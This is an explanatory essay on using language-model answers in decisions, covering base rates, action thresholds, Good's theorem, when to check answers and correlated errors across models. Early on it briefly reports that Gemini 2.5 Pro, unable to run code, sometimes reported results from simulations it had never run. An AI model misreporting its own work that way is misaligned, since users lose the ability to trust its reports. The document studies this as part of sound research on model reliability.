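When a problem states all the relevant numbers, recent models can combine them almost perfectly, provided they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented families of proteins so that models couldn't rely on memory. They gave each model the starting probabilities of eight protein classes and the information needed to calculate how likely each class was to produce each experimental result. The model then saw up to six results and had to give each class's probability.

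Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models tested did badly. By the end, the probability they gave to the correct class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal program using Bayes' theorem. The newer models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answer, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

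Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version that needed a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it matched the ideal program.

Tests based on everyday descriptions are less reassuring, though many used older models. In one classic problem, people guess someone's job from a description of their personality, and they tend to ignore how common each job is. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that language models made the same mistake when the prompt stated the base rate. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that recent commercial models did significantly worse on simple probability problems with counterintuitive answers than their performance on much harder mathematics would suggest.

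Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a more favourable result with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of 840 sessions, a model read about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. It estimated the chance that each was the doctor, before and after it was told that one of them had performed surgery. It also estimated the shares of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery. The final estimates were close to what Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own numbers.

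But this is weak evidence that the models use base rates well. In at least 99% of sessions, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurses perform surgery, anyone who has performed it must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. The order of the questions also mattered. Claude was always 100% sure who the doctor was when it estimated the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

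Warning the model may not fix the problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, added a warning about mental shortcuts to judgement problems covering base-rate neglect and three other biases. Accuracy fell by 4.4% across the three older models they tested. Their results don't separate base-rate neglect from the other biases, so the warning may have improved accuracy on some and reduced it on others.

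A person asking about two medicines usually gives the model no numbers, so the model has to supply the base rate as well as use it. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested this on five medical cases that 553 clinicians had also answered. OpenAI's o1-preview estimated the chance of disease before and after a test result about as well as the earlier GPT-4, and did better only on a heart stress test. In one case, about bacteria in the urine without symptoms, GPT-4's estimates before the test were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the clinicians' by 32, according to Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities* (2023). The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that both clinicians and models overestimated how likely the rarer conditions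 were. Both models are long out of date, but any model that starts with too high a base rate will overestimate the chance of disease, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

If you ask for the base rate and the final probability as separate questions, it is better to ask both in the same conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for related probabilities in separate chats, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the cases. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers conflicted in 3 of the 30 cases, and Gemma's in 1.

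### Screening for something rare

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used language models for over a year to estimate daily how much of what its users see violates its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which samples posts and has a model label each one as a violation or not. The model is about 15 times faster than human reviewers and costs less than a tenth as much, with decisions of similar quality. Pinterest's system uses these labels to measure violations but doesn't use them to remove posts.

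Violations of some Pinterest rules are very rare. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential, but they work through an example in which 0.1% of views are of violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (a specificity of 99.9%). In a million views, 1,000 would be of violating posts, and the model would wrongly flag 999 others. If the model caught every violation, half of the flagged views would be of harmless posts, and Pinterest's estimate of the problem would be twice the true figure. If the model missed 10% of the violations, the estimate would still be 90% too high.

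The company therefore writes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms, while requiring it to catch enough of the violations. It can also correct the total with a formula that works backwards from the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

In the example with perfect sensitivity, the measured rate is 0.1999%, and the formula recovers the true 0.1%. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which flagged posts are harmless. Small changes in the false alarm rate also change the result a lot, and Pinterest estimates that rate by having people check some of the model's labels.

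Replacing those people with another model could be badly misleading. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates a perfect diagnostic program that researchers score against a language model's labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the labelling model finds all of them but also labels 90 healthy patients as ill. The perfect program flags only 100 of the 190 patients labelled ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%.

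When experts review false alarms from Pinterest's model, they typically find posts that come close to breaking the rules. If the measured rate suddenly rises, the team has the model relabel the same posts and asks experts to review the flagged posts that most affect the estimate before accepting that the rise is real.

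## Can a more accurate model lead to worse decisions?

A model that makes fewer mistakes can still lead to worse decisions if its mistakes do more damage. With the two medicines, for example, a missed danger is usually much worse than a false alarm, but each lowers accuracy by the same amount.

### The action threshold

Suppose the chance that a pair of medicines is harmful is p. Avoiding a safe pair has a loss of F, for false alarm, and taking a harmful pair has a loss of M, for miss. If you avoid the pair, your expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If you take it, your expected loss is p × M. Avoiding it is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

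p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and you should act on whatever is more likely to be true. It falls to 10% if a miss is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. When 1% of pairs were harmful, a "harmful" answer from the 90% accurate model raised the chance of harm to only 8%. You should still avoid the pair if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the pair is probably safe.

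Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment benefits someone who has the disease and H is how much it harms someone who doesn't. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with suspected lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Two patients with the same chance of disease can also have different thresholds, because one may mind a particular outcome more than the other does.

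Each loss is measured against the best choice in the same situation. In the umbrella example, getting wet had a loss of 10, but carrying the umbrella would still have had a loss of 1, so the loss from a miss is 9 and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it is easy to count a risk twice when the outcome you fear is part of how you define the disease. If p is the chance of a serious reaction, M is the loss from that reaction. If p is only the chance that the medicines interact, and one interaction in ten causes a serious reaction, M is about a tenth of that loss.

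### Two models compared

Suppose 10% of pairs are harmful and you can choose between two models. Model A flags half of the harmful pairs and none of the safe ones. Model B flags 95% of the harmful pairs and 10% of the safe ones. The last three rows give the total loss from following each model on 1,000 pairs, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Per 1,000 pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
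| Harmful pairs missed, out of 100 | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 900 safe pairs | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90.5% |
| Loss if a miss costs 1 | 50 | 95 |
| Loss if a miss costs 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss if a miss costs 10 | 500 | 140 |

Model B prevents 45 misses but adds 90 false alarms, so it is better if a miss does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. That will often be true for medicines, but if the second medicine is the only good treatment for a serious infection, wrongly avoiding it could be as bad as an interaction.

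The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of pairs were harmful, B would prevent 4.5 misses per 1,000 pairs and raise 99 false alarms, so a miss would have to be 22 times as bad as a false alarm for B to break even.

If a miss is bad enough, it is better to avoid every pair than to follow Model A. Of the 950 pairs that A labels safe, 50 (5.3%) are harmful. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, it is better to avoid any pair with more than a 3.2% chance of harm, which includes the pairs A labels safe. Avoiding every pair has a loss of 900, compared with 1,500 for following A, even though treating every pair as harmful is right only 10% of the time and A is right 95% of the time.

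*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives a similar example, in which 20% of surgical patients have cancer that has spread, and missing it is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The paper scores each option by its net benefit, which is the number of cases found minus 1/19 of a case for each false alarm.

| Per 1,000 patients | Cases found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Share of patients misjudged | Net benefit |
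|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 100 | 40 | 14% | 98 |
| Sensitive test | 190 | 400 | 41% | 169 |
| Treat everyone | 200 | 800 | 80% | 158 |

The test with the fewest errors is the worst of the three options. Assel and colleagues find the same problem with models that give probabilities. A model that overestimated everyone's risk had a larger average squared error than one that underestimated it, but it led to better treatment decisions because its mistakes were mostly of the less harmful kind.

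### Can one source be better for every decision?

Whether A or B is better depends on your losses, but some sources are better than others whatever your losses are. In *Comparison of Experiments*, the mathematician David Blackwell (1951) called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, you can achieve any expected losses with the first that you could with the second. Equivalently, you could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first, as Paxton (2026) notes in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

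For example, suppose a friend reads you Model B's answers over a bad phone line and you mishear one in ten of them. What you hear has a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 82%. You would never do better using the answers you hear than using B's actual answers, whatever the base rate and your losses.

Blackwell also gives a simple test for comparing two sources that each have two possible answers. Assuming even odds of harm at the start, we calculate the probability of harm after each answer from each source. One source is more informative than the other only if the other's two probabilities fall within the range between its own two.

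| Chance of harm, starting from 50% | After "safe" | After "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 33% | 100% |
| Model B | 5% | 90% |
| Model B over the bad line | 15% | 83% |

Model B's figures enclose those for the bad line. But neither A's figures nor B's enclose the other's, so neither model is better for every decision. A is better at confirming that a pair is harmful, and B is better at ruling harm out.

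A and B could be the same model with different cut-offs, one answering "harmful" only when harm seems certain and the other whenever it seems a real possibility. If the model gave you a probability instead, you could apply either cut-off yourself, so the probability would be at least as informative as both answers together.

The most accurate source can also be the least informative. When only 1% of pairs are harmful, always answering "safe" is more accurate than following Model B. But someone who has B can still ignore it and always answer "safe", so B is more informative.

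Blackwell's ordering assumes that you know how often each source makes each kind of mistake and that you respond to each answer in the way that minimizes your expected loss. It also compares the sources on their own, but you usually know something about the question already. Blackwell proved that the more informative source stays more informative when you combine each with a third source whose errors are independent of both. If the third source is your own judgement, its errors may well not be independent, and a model that is worse on its own could then be more useful to you.

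### Can a free answer make you worse off?

Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and, as before, 10% of pairs are harmful. Without a model, the best you can do is avoid every pair, with a loss of 900 per 1,000 pairs. Following Model A lowers this to 500, and following Model B lowers it to 140. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for an ideal reasoner, free information cannot raise the expected loss. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

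The proof is short. If you decide before hearing the answer, you have to choose one action whatever the answer would have been. If you wait, you can choose the best action for each answer. You could still choose the same action every time, so waiting can't be worse on average:

average of the lowest expected loss after each answer ≤ lowest expected loss without an answer.

The two sides are equal if no answer would change what you do. When a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, you avoid the pair whatever Model A answers, so A has no value to you.

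According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, the theorem assumes that you update your probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the best expected result. It also assumes that getting the information takes no money, time or effort and doesn't affect how well any of your actions would turn out. The guarantee covers only what you should expect beforehand, since a particular answer can mislead you.

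If an assumption of Good's theorem fails, free information can do harm. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and you can first find out who the novel's villain is. That would spoil the novel, so you would rather choose without knowing.

In a stranger example from Ahmed and Salow, a clock has 60 unmarked positions, and at a glance you can only place its hand to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you think the hand is probably at an even number, and you are wrong. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. If someone offers you 60-cent bets on odd and even that pay $1 for a correct answer, you will buy the losing bet whenever you look. The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your glance has taught you, because otherwise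 you could work out that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether you can be unable to tell this.

A language model's typed answer is much easier to identify than the position of the clock's hand, so the clock example is not a serious worry here. A more common problem is that people aren't ideal reasoners. You may give the answer too much weight, or spend an hour worrying about a false alarm.

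### Advice for a particular person

A more accurate model can be less useful to you because it is good at the same things you are. In the earlier tax example, the person was right 60% of the time on tax and 85% on town rules, and the model was right 95% of the time on tax and 65% on town rules. Suppose a new model is right 80% of the time on tax and 84% on town rules. Its overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 80% for the old one. But if the person uses the better source for each subject, they will be right 90% of the time with the old model and only 82.5% with the new one.

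*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) describes a related effect for people who accept a program's confident answers and verify the rest. A program that makes more mistakes can be more useful to them if it is also confidently right more often, because they then have less to verify. The paper therefore proposes training a program to maximise the result it and the person achieve together.

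Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, built advisers on this principle. Each adviser learns from records of an expert's decisions, how confident the expert was, and when the expert accepted advice. If it disagrees with the expert, it estimates

expected loss = P(expert accepts) × loss from the advice + P(expert refuses) × loss from the expert's own decision + cost of considering the disagreement.

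The adviser gives advice only if the expected loss from doing so is lower than the expected loss from leaving the expert alone. Wolczynski and colleagues tested these advisers on simulated experts, using data about heart disease, loans and staff departures. The advisers were sets of simple rules, so the results may not carry over to language models.

In one test, missing heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The simulated expert recognised the disease in only 60% of the younger patients who had it, but correctly diagnosed 95% of the other patients. A standard adviser, which gave advice on every patient, increased the expert's total errors by 41% and hardly changed the total loss. The tailored adviser increased errors by 18% but substantially reduced the loss. It corrected 71% of the misses among younger patients, compared with 49% for the standard adviser, and most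 of the errors it added were false alarms.

In another test, the expert was right 83% of the time and the standard adviser 78%. The standard adviser made the expert's decisions worse even when considering its advice carried no penalty, while the tailored one helped or at least did no harm. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that an adviser can help a person without being more accurate than they are, and that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will help.

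These advisers favour advice that the expert is likely to accept, which could be dangerous if they could overstate their confidence. But the confidence they report is the measured accuracy of the rule behind the advice, so they can select when to advise but can't inflate that figure. An ordinary chatbot isn't tailored to its user in this way, but the user can ask it how likely harm is and apply their own threshold.

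### Rare disasters

Accuracy is especially misleading when a few errors are far worse than the rest. Suppose one model is 99% accurate and makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers. Ninety-nine of them have a loss of 1, but one has a loss of 1,000, for a total of 1,099. Another model is only 95% accurate, but each of its 500 mistakes has a loss of 1, so its total loss is 500, less than half that of the first model. A test of 200 questions would probably not reveal this, because it has a 98% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

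Even a small chance of disaster adds up if you take it often. If each answer you follow has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing you, your chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 37%.

When you bet repeatedly, the average result can also differ from what will probably happen to you. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about whether a share price will rise, and each time you can bet at even odds. If you bet everything you have each time, your expected wealth grows by 20% per bet, reaching about six times what you started with after ten bets. But there is a 99.4% chance that you would have nothing by then, because a single loss takes all your money. The average is high only because of the 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times what you started with. If you bet a fifth of your money each time instead, you can never lose it all, and winning 60 bets out of 100 multiplies your money by about 7.5.

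This is a good argument against maximising expected money, but not against maximising expected utility. If doubling your money is equally valuable to you however much you have, then losing everything is infinitely bad, and you maximise expected utility by betting exactly a fifth of your money. The loss from a fatal mistake should likewise include everything you would have gone on to do.

There is also a positive case for expected utility, which is the only known theory that obeys every mathematical axiom of rational choice, according to *Rational decision making in medicine*. One of these axioms is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. Some philosophers think you may reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than their probability and loss would justify. But Good's theorem doesn't hold for everyone who does this, so some of them may sometimes have to refuse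 free information to avoid later making a choice they now disapprove of.

A better reason for extra caution is that you rarely know the probability of a disaster. Suppose a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so your threshold is about 0.1%. The model has labelled 1,000 pairs safe, and none of them caused a disaster. If you began by treating every possible rate of disaster as equally likely, you should now estimate the risk for the next such pair at 1 in 1,002, almost equal to the threshold. But if the true rate were three times as high, you would still have a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 1,000 pairs. A cautious person might therefore want about 3,000 pairs without a disaster before relying on the model.

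Someone who maximises expected utility can correctly reply that the estimate of 1 in 1,002 already allows for a higher rate, but the estimate depends heavily on a starting assumption that is hard to justify. It treats a 50% rate of disaster as no less likely than a 0.01% rate, which is probably too pessimistic, and a different assumption could put you well below the threshold. On the other hand, your own pair may be more obscure than the ones in the test. When reasonable assumptions can put you on either side of the threshold and the worst outcome is irreversible, it makes sense to lean towards the safer action.

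Caution can't mean refusing every chance of disaster, though. If you treated death as infinitely bad, you could neither take nor refuse a medicine you might need, because both choices carry some risk of death.

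## When is an answer worth checking, and what do unnoticed errors cost?

A cautious person can check a language model's answer instead of ignoring it. For example, if the answer is that your two medicines are safe together, you can ring the pharmacist before you take them. But checking takes time and can miss a mistake, so not every answer is worth checking.

### The checking rule

Suppose the model is wrong with probability e. A check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. An undetected error, meaning a wrong answer that you act on because nobody noticed it was wrong, has a loss of U. A caught error has a smaller loss, K, because you still have to find the right answer. Your expected loss is

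- without checking: e × U
- with checking: c + e × d × K + e × (1 − d) × U

If you subtract one from the other, you find that checking is better when

c < e × d × (U − K).

An answer is worth checking when the effort of checking is less than the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the harm that catching it prevents.

Suppose a check costs 2 and catches 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs 100 while a caught one costs 10. Checking then reduces the expected cost of errors by e × 0.8 × 90, or 72e, where e is the model's error rate. An answer is therefore worth checking if the model is wrong more than 2/72, or about 2.8%, of the time, which means its accuracy is below about 97.2%.

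You can apply the rule to each question separately. If the model is 98% accurate, checking an ordinary answer isn't worthwhile, because the check costs 2 and saves only 1.44 on average. But if an undetected error would cost 1,000, the same check saves almost 16. Checking is also more worthwhile for answers with low stated confidence, if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

The formula assumes that a check never rejects a right answer. Suppose it rejects one right answer in ten, and each false alarm means a loss of 10 because you go looking for an answer you already had. Checking is then worthwhile only when accuracy is below 95.9%.

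### A better model can leave more undetected errors

The table gives the best policy for models of different accuracy, with the same costs as before and no false alarms.

| Accuracy | Best policy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Undetected errors per 1,000 | Loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Check | 50 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 97% | Check | 30 | 6 | 2.84 |
| 98% | Don't check | 20 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 99% | Don't check | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

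If you switch from the 95% accurate model to the 98% accurate one, checking answers is no longer worthwhile. The new model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but you act on twice as many because you no longer catch any. Switching and not checking is still rational, because your loss per question falls from 3.4 to 2.0. The extra undetected errors add 1.0 per question, but you save 2.0 on checks and 0.4 on dealing with the errors they caught.

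A model has to be more than 99% accurate before its unchecked answers contain fewer undetected errors than the checked answers of the 95% accurate model. So a falling error rate does not by itself show that people are acting on fewer errors, because they may also have stopped checking.

### Errors you don't hear about

To use the rule, you need to know how often the model is wrong, but you learn this mainly from the errors you notice. If your checks catch 80% of errors and you check 1,000 answers from the 95% accurate model, you will catch 40 of the 50 errors and might conclude that the model is 96% accurate. If you know your checks catch 80% of errors, you can correct for this by dividing the 4% error rate you observed by 0.8, which gives 5%.

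If you don't check, your estimate of the model's accuracy can be much further off. Suppose you notice only one error in four without checking. The 95% accurate model will then seem to be wrong 12.5 times in 1,000, which would make it 98.75% accurate. That is above the 97.2% threshold, so under the rule you don't check, and you never find out that your estimate is wrong. You lose 5 per question when you could be losing 3.4.

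*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Some respondents had checked answers at first but stopped as they came to trust them. Others, 11% of those who described their habits, check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who do only this will miss any error that is hard to spot.

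A better approach is to check a random sample, including answers that look fine. Suppose you check 200 answers from the 95% accurate model and catch 8 errors. After correcting for the errors you missed, you would estimate an error rate of 5% and go back to checking everything. The 200 checks cost 400, but you then save 1.6 per question, so you recover that cost within 250 questions. The checking rule leaves out these later savings because it includes only the benefit of each check for the answer being checked.

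### Long tasks and many users

The rule also treats each answer as a separate decision. But suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99^100). For it to succeed 90% of the time, the model would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

If you check every step and fix the 80% of errors that your checks catch, the chance of success rises to 82%. Each check is worth more when you also check the other steps. Checking only one step adds just 0.3 percentage points, because the result will probably be wrong anyway. Checking the last step after the other 99 adds 0.7 points. The chance of success can be higher in real tasks, because a later step may expose an earlier mistake, as when a program won't run.

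When many people rely on the same model, they can also all make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 people put the same question to 1,000 independent sources that are each 98% accurate, about 20 of them will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that is 98% accurate and always gives the same answer, there is a 98% chance that nobody is misled and a 2% chance that everyone is. On average, 20 people are misled in both cases, but every hospital making the same mistake on the same day is much worse than a few hospitals making different ones.

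One advantage of shared errors is that one person can find them for everyone. Checking the 98% accurate model costs each person 2 and saves them an expected 1.44, so none of them has a reason to do it. But if one person checked and told the other 999, the total expected saving would be 1,440. People who consider only their own losses will therefore check too little, so it makes sense for a company or a public body to check common questions for everyone.

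Using different models spreads the risk less than you might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a simulated job market with real résumés, in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none. Many of these rejections may have been correct, but if one model underrates an applicant, the others are likely to as well.

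### Using a second model as the check

You could also check a model's answer by asking another model, which is much cheaper than asking an expert. A second model exposes an error only if it gives a different answer, so

share of errors exposed = 1 − P(second model wrong, given that the first is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

If the second model were 95% accurate and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would expose at least 95% of the first model's errors. Real models share far too many mistakes for this to happen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, most of which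 had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with about 13% for random choices.

More accurate models were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. So choosing a second model from another company helps a little, but it doesn't make the errors independent.

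Asking many models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The most popular answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but part of the reason must also be that Gemini's vote counted no more than that of a model that was right 57.7% of the time.

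Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation of r between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions, and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, though, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

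Models' forecasting errors can be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by Kohli's formula.

A second model can still be very useful for deciding which answers to check by other means. Suppose the first model is 98% accurate and the second is 95% accurate. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time, and 60% of those times it gives the same wrong answer. In 1,000 questions:

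| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 940 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 6 | 14 |

When the models disagree, the first is wrong 26% of the time, far above the 2.8% at which checking is worthwhile. When they agree, it is wrong only 0.6% of the time. It therefore makes sense to check the 54 disagreements yourself and accept the other 946 answers. If asking the second model adds 0.1 to your loss per question, the total is 1.2, compared with 2.0 if you don't check. The number of undetected errors falls from 20 to about 9, six of which both models made.

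You can also give a model the source and ask whether it supports the answer. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with legal citations by showing models a passage and the text it cited, then asking whether the citation supported the claim. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models noticed 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, to point to a different page of the same case, they noticed 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions. They tended to accept any page on the right topic.

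Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In the court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and rejected 4%. Some of the altered citations may have been acceptable, since legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

The share of errors a check catches therefore depends on the kind of error. If models stop making obvious mistakes first as they improve, the remaining ones will be harder to catch. Suppose a model improves from 95% to 97% accuracy, but your checks then catch only half of its errors. Checking would then be worthwhile only below 95.6% accuracy, so it would make sense to stop, and undetected errors would triple from 10 to 30 per 1,000 answers.

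### How advice can discourage further inquiry

Even advice that is never wrong can make decisions worse if it stops people from looking further. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who hears free advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. The person draws the right conclusions from the advice and makes the best choice at each stage. The paper defines decision quality as the expected value of the final action, and net value as decision quality minus the cost of the extra information.

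In their main example, a doctor has to decide whom to treat. Some patients are at low risk and benefit slightly from treatment, some are unsuitable for it and would suffer harm, and some are severely ill and benefit a lot. The doctor can't tell them apart without tests, and a test costs more the more it reduces the doctor's uncertainty. An AI system then identifies every severe case perfectly, but it can't tell the other two groups apart. For 1,000 patients:

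| | Low risk | Unsuitable | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 600 | 100 |
| Value of treating each | +1 | −3 | +3 |
| Treated without the AI system | 133 | 9 | 86 |
| Treated with the AI system | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without the AI system, decision quality is 133 − 27 + 258 = 364. With it, the doctor treats only the 100 severe patients, so decision quality falls by 17.6%, to 300. The doctor treats 14 more severe patients and avoids harming 9 unsuitable ones, but 133 low-risk patients miss out on a treatment that would have helped them.

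The doctor stops testing once the AI system has found the severe patients. Before that, the tests found those patients, which was very valuable, as well as some low-risk ones. Now testing would only help tell low-risk patients from unsuitable ones, and that benefit is too small to justify testing.

You can check this with a formula. Under the example's pricing rule for tests, a doctor who would otherwise treat nobody should buy tests only if the average of e^v is above 1, where v is the value of treating a patient and e is about 2.718. Before the advice, this average is 0.3e + 0.6e^−3 + 0.1e^3 = 2.85. For the 900 patients who aren't severely ill, it is (1/3)e + (2/3)e^−3 = 0.94, which is slightly too low to justify testing.

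The doctor isn't making a mistake. The tests cost 244, so net value rises from 120 to 300. This fits Good's theorem that free information can't make an ideal reasoner expect to do worse. When tests are priced this way, advice never lowers net value, although it can under other pricing, because the advice may change what the next test costs. But a patient who cares about getting the right treatment and doesn't bear the cost of the tests would, on average, be better off if the doctor didn't have the AI system.

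Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower average decision quality when there are only two possible states, such as having a disease or not. A doctor then tests until the probability of disease reaches one of two stopping points, say 5% or 80%. If the advice leaves the probability between those points, the doctor keeps testing until it reaches one of them, so the decisions are as good as before. If the advice moves the probability past a stopping point, the doctor stops, but is already more certain than the tests would have made them.

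When there are three possible states, advice can answer one question and lead you to skip tests that would also have answered another. Your two medicines may be an example, because an interaction can be absent, mild or dangerous. If a model correctly rules out a dangerous interaction, you may not ask the pharmacist, who would have told you about a mild one.

More informative advice doesn't always fix this. Whenever some advice lowers decision quality, you can construct a series of increasingly informative advice, from no advice to perfect advice, in which decision quality first falls and then rises. The paper doesn't estimate how common such cases are, and the harm can be small. In another of its examples, with four diagnoses of unequal importance, decision quality falls by only 0.6%.

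### How often people check

Most people report that they check at least some answers. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable reply, 75% said they check at least sometimes (13% always), and 24% said they check rarely or never. In the *Alignment Debt* (2025) survey, 84.6% of respondents said they compare AI answers with outside sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that high stakes prompt 38.9% of people to check, as the checking rule recommends, but that people don't check consistently.

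Records of conversations contain much less checking. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 and found that users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced something like a document or a program. But the researchers couldn't see whether users looked something up or tested a program elsewhere, so the true rates are probably higher.

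An experiment at Penn State built a way to check answers into a chatbot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how 477 people used a health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. When people could click a button to verify the answer, nearly half did. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked, and a small warning icon wasn't enough to lower it. People who clicked may have been more sceptical to begin with, but the result still suggests that warnings work much less well than checks.

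Lack of knowledge can be a bigger obstacle to checking than lack of time. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people, most of them experienced users, in 2026. About half described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a document, a test or another person. The barrier they mentioned most was that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge the answer. In terms of the rule, their checks caught too few errors. This is a serious limitation because people often ask a model about things they don't know.

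### What checking costs in legal work

Lawyers who use language models have to check that the cases they cite exist and support their arguments. *Parthenon Law* (2026) prices a lawyer's time at $349 an hour, so a ten-minute citation check would cost about $58. Penalties for not checking vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over a brief with invented authorities. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who ended the case as a punishment and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000.

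Suppose a check catches 80% of false citations and a caught one costs nothing. If an undetected false citation costs $3,000, checking saves money when more than 2.4% of citations are false. If it costs $39,000, that threshold falls to 0.19%, or about one in 540.

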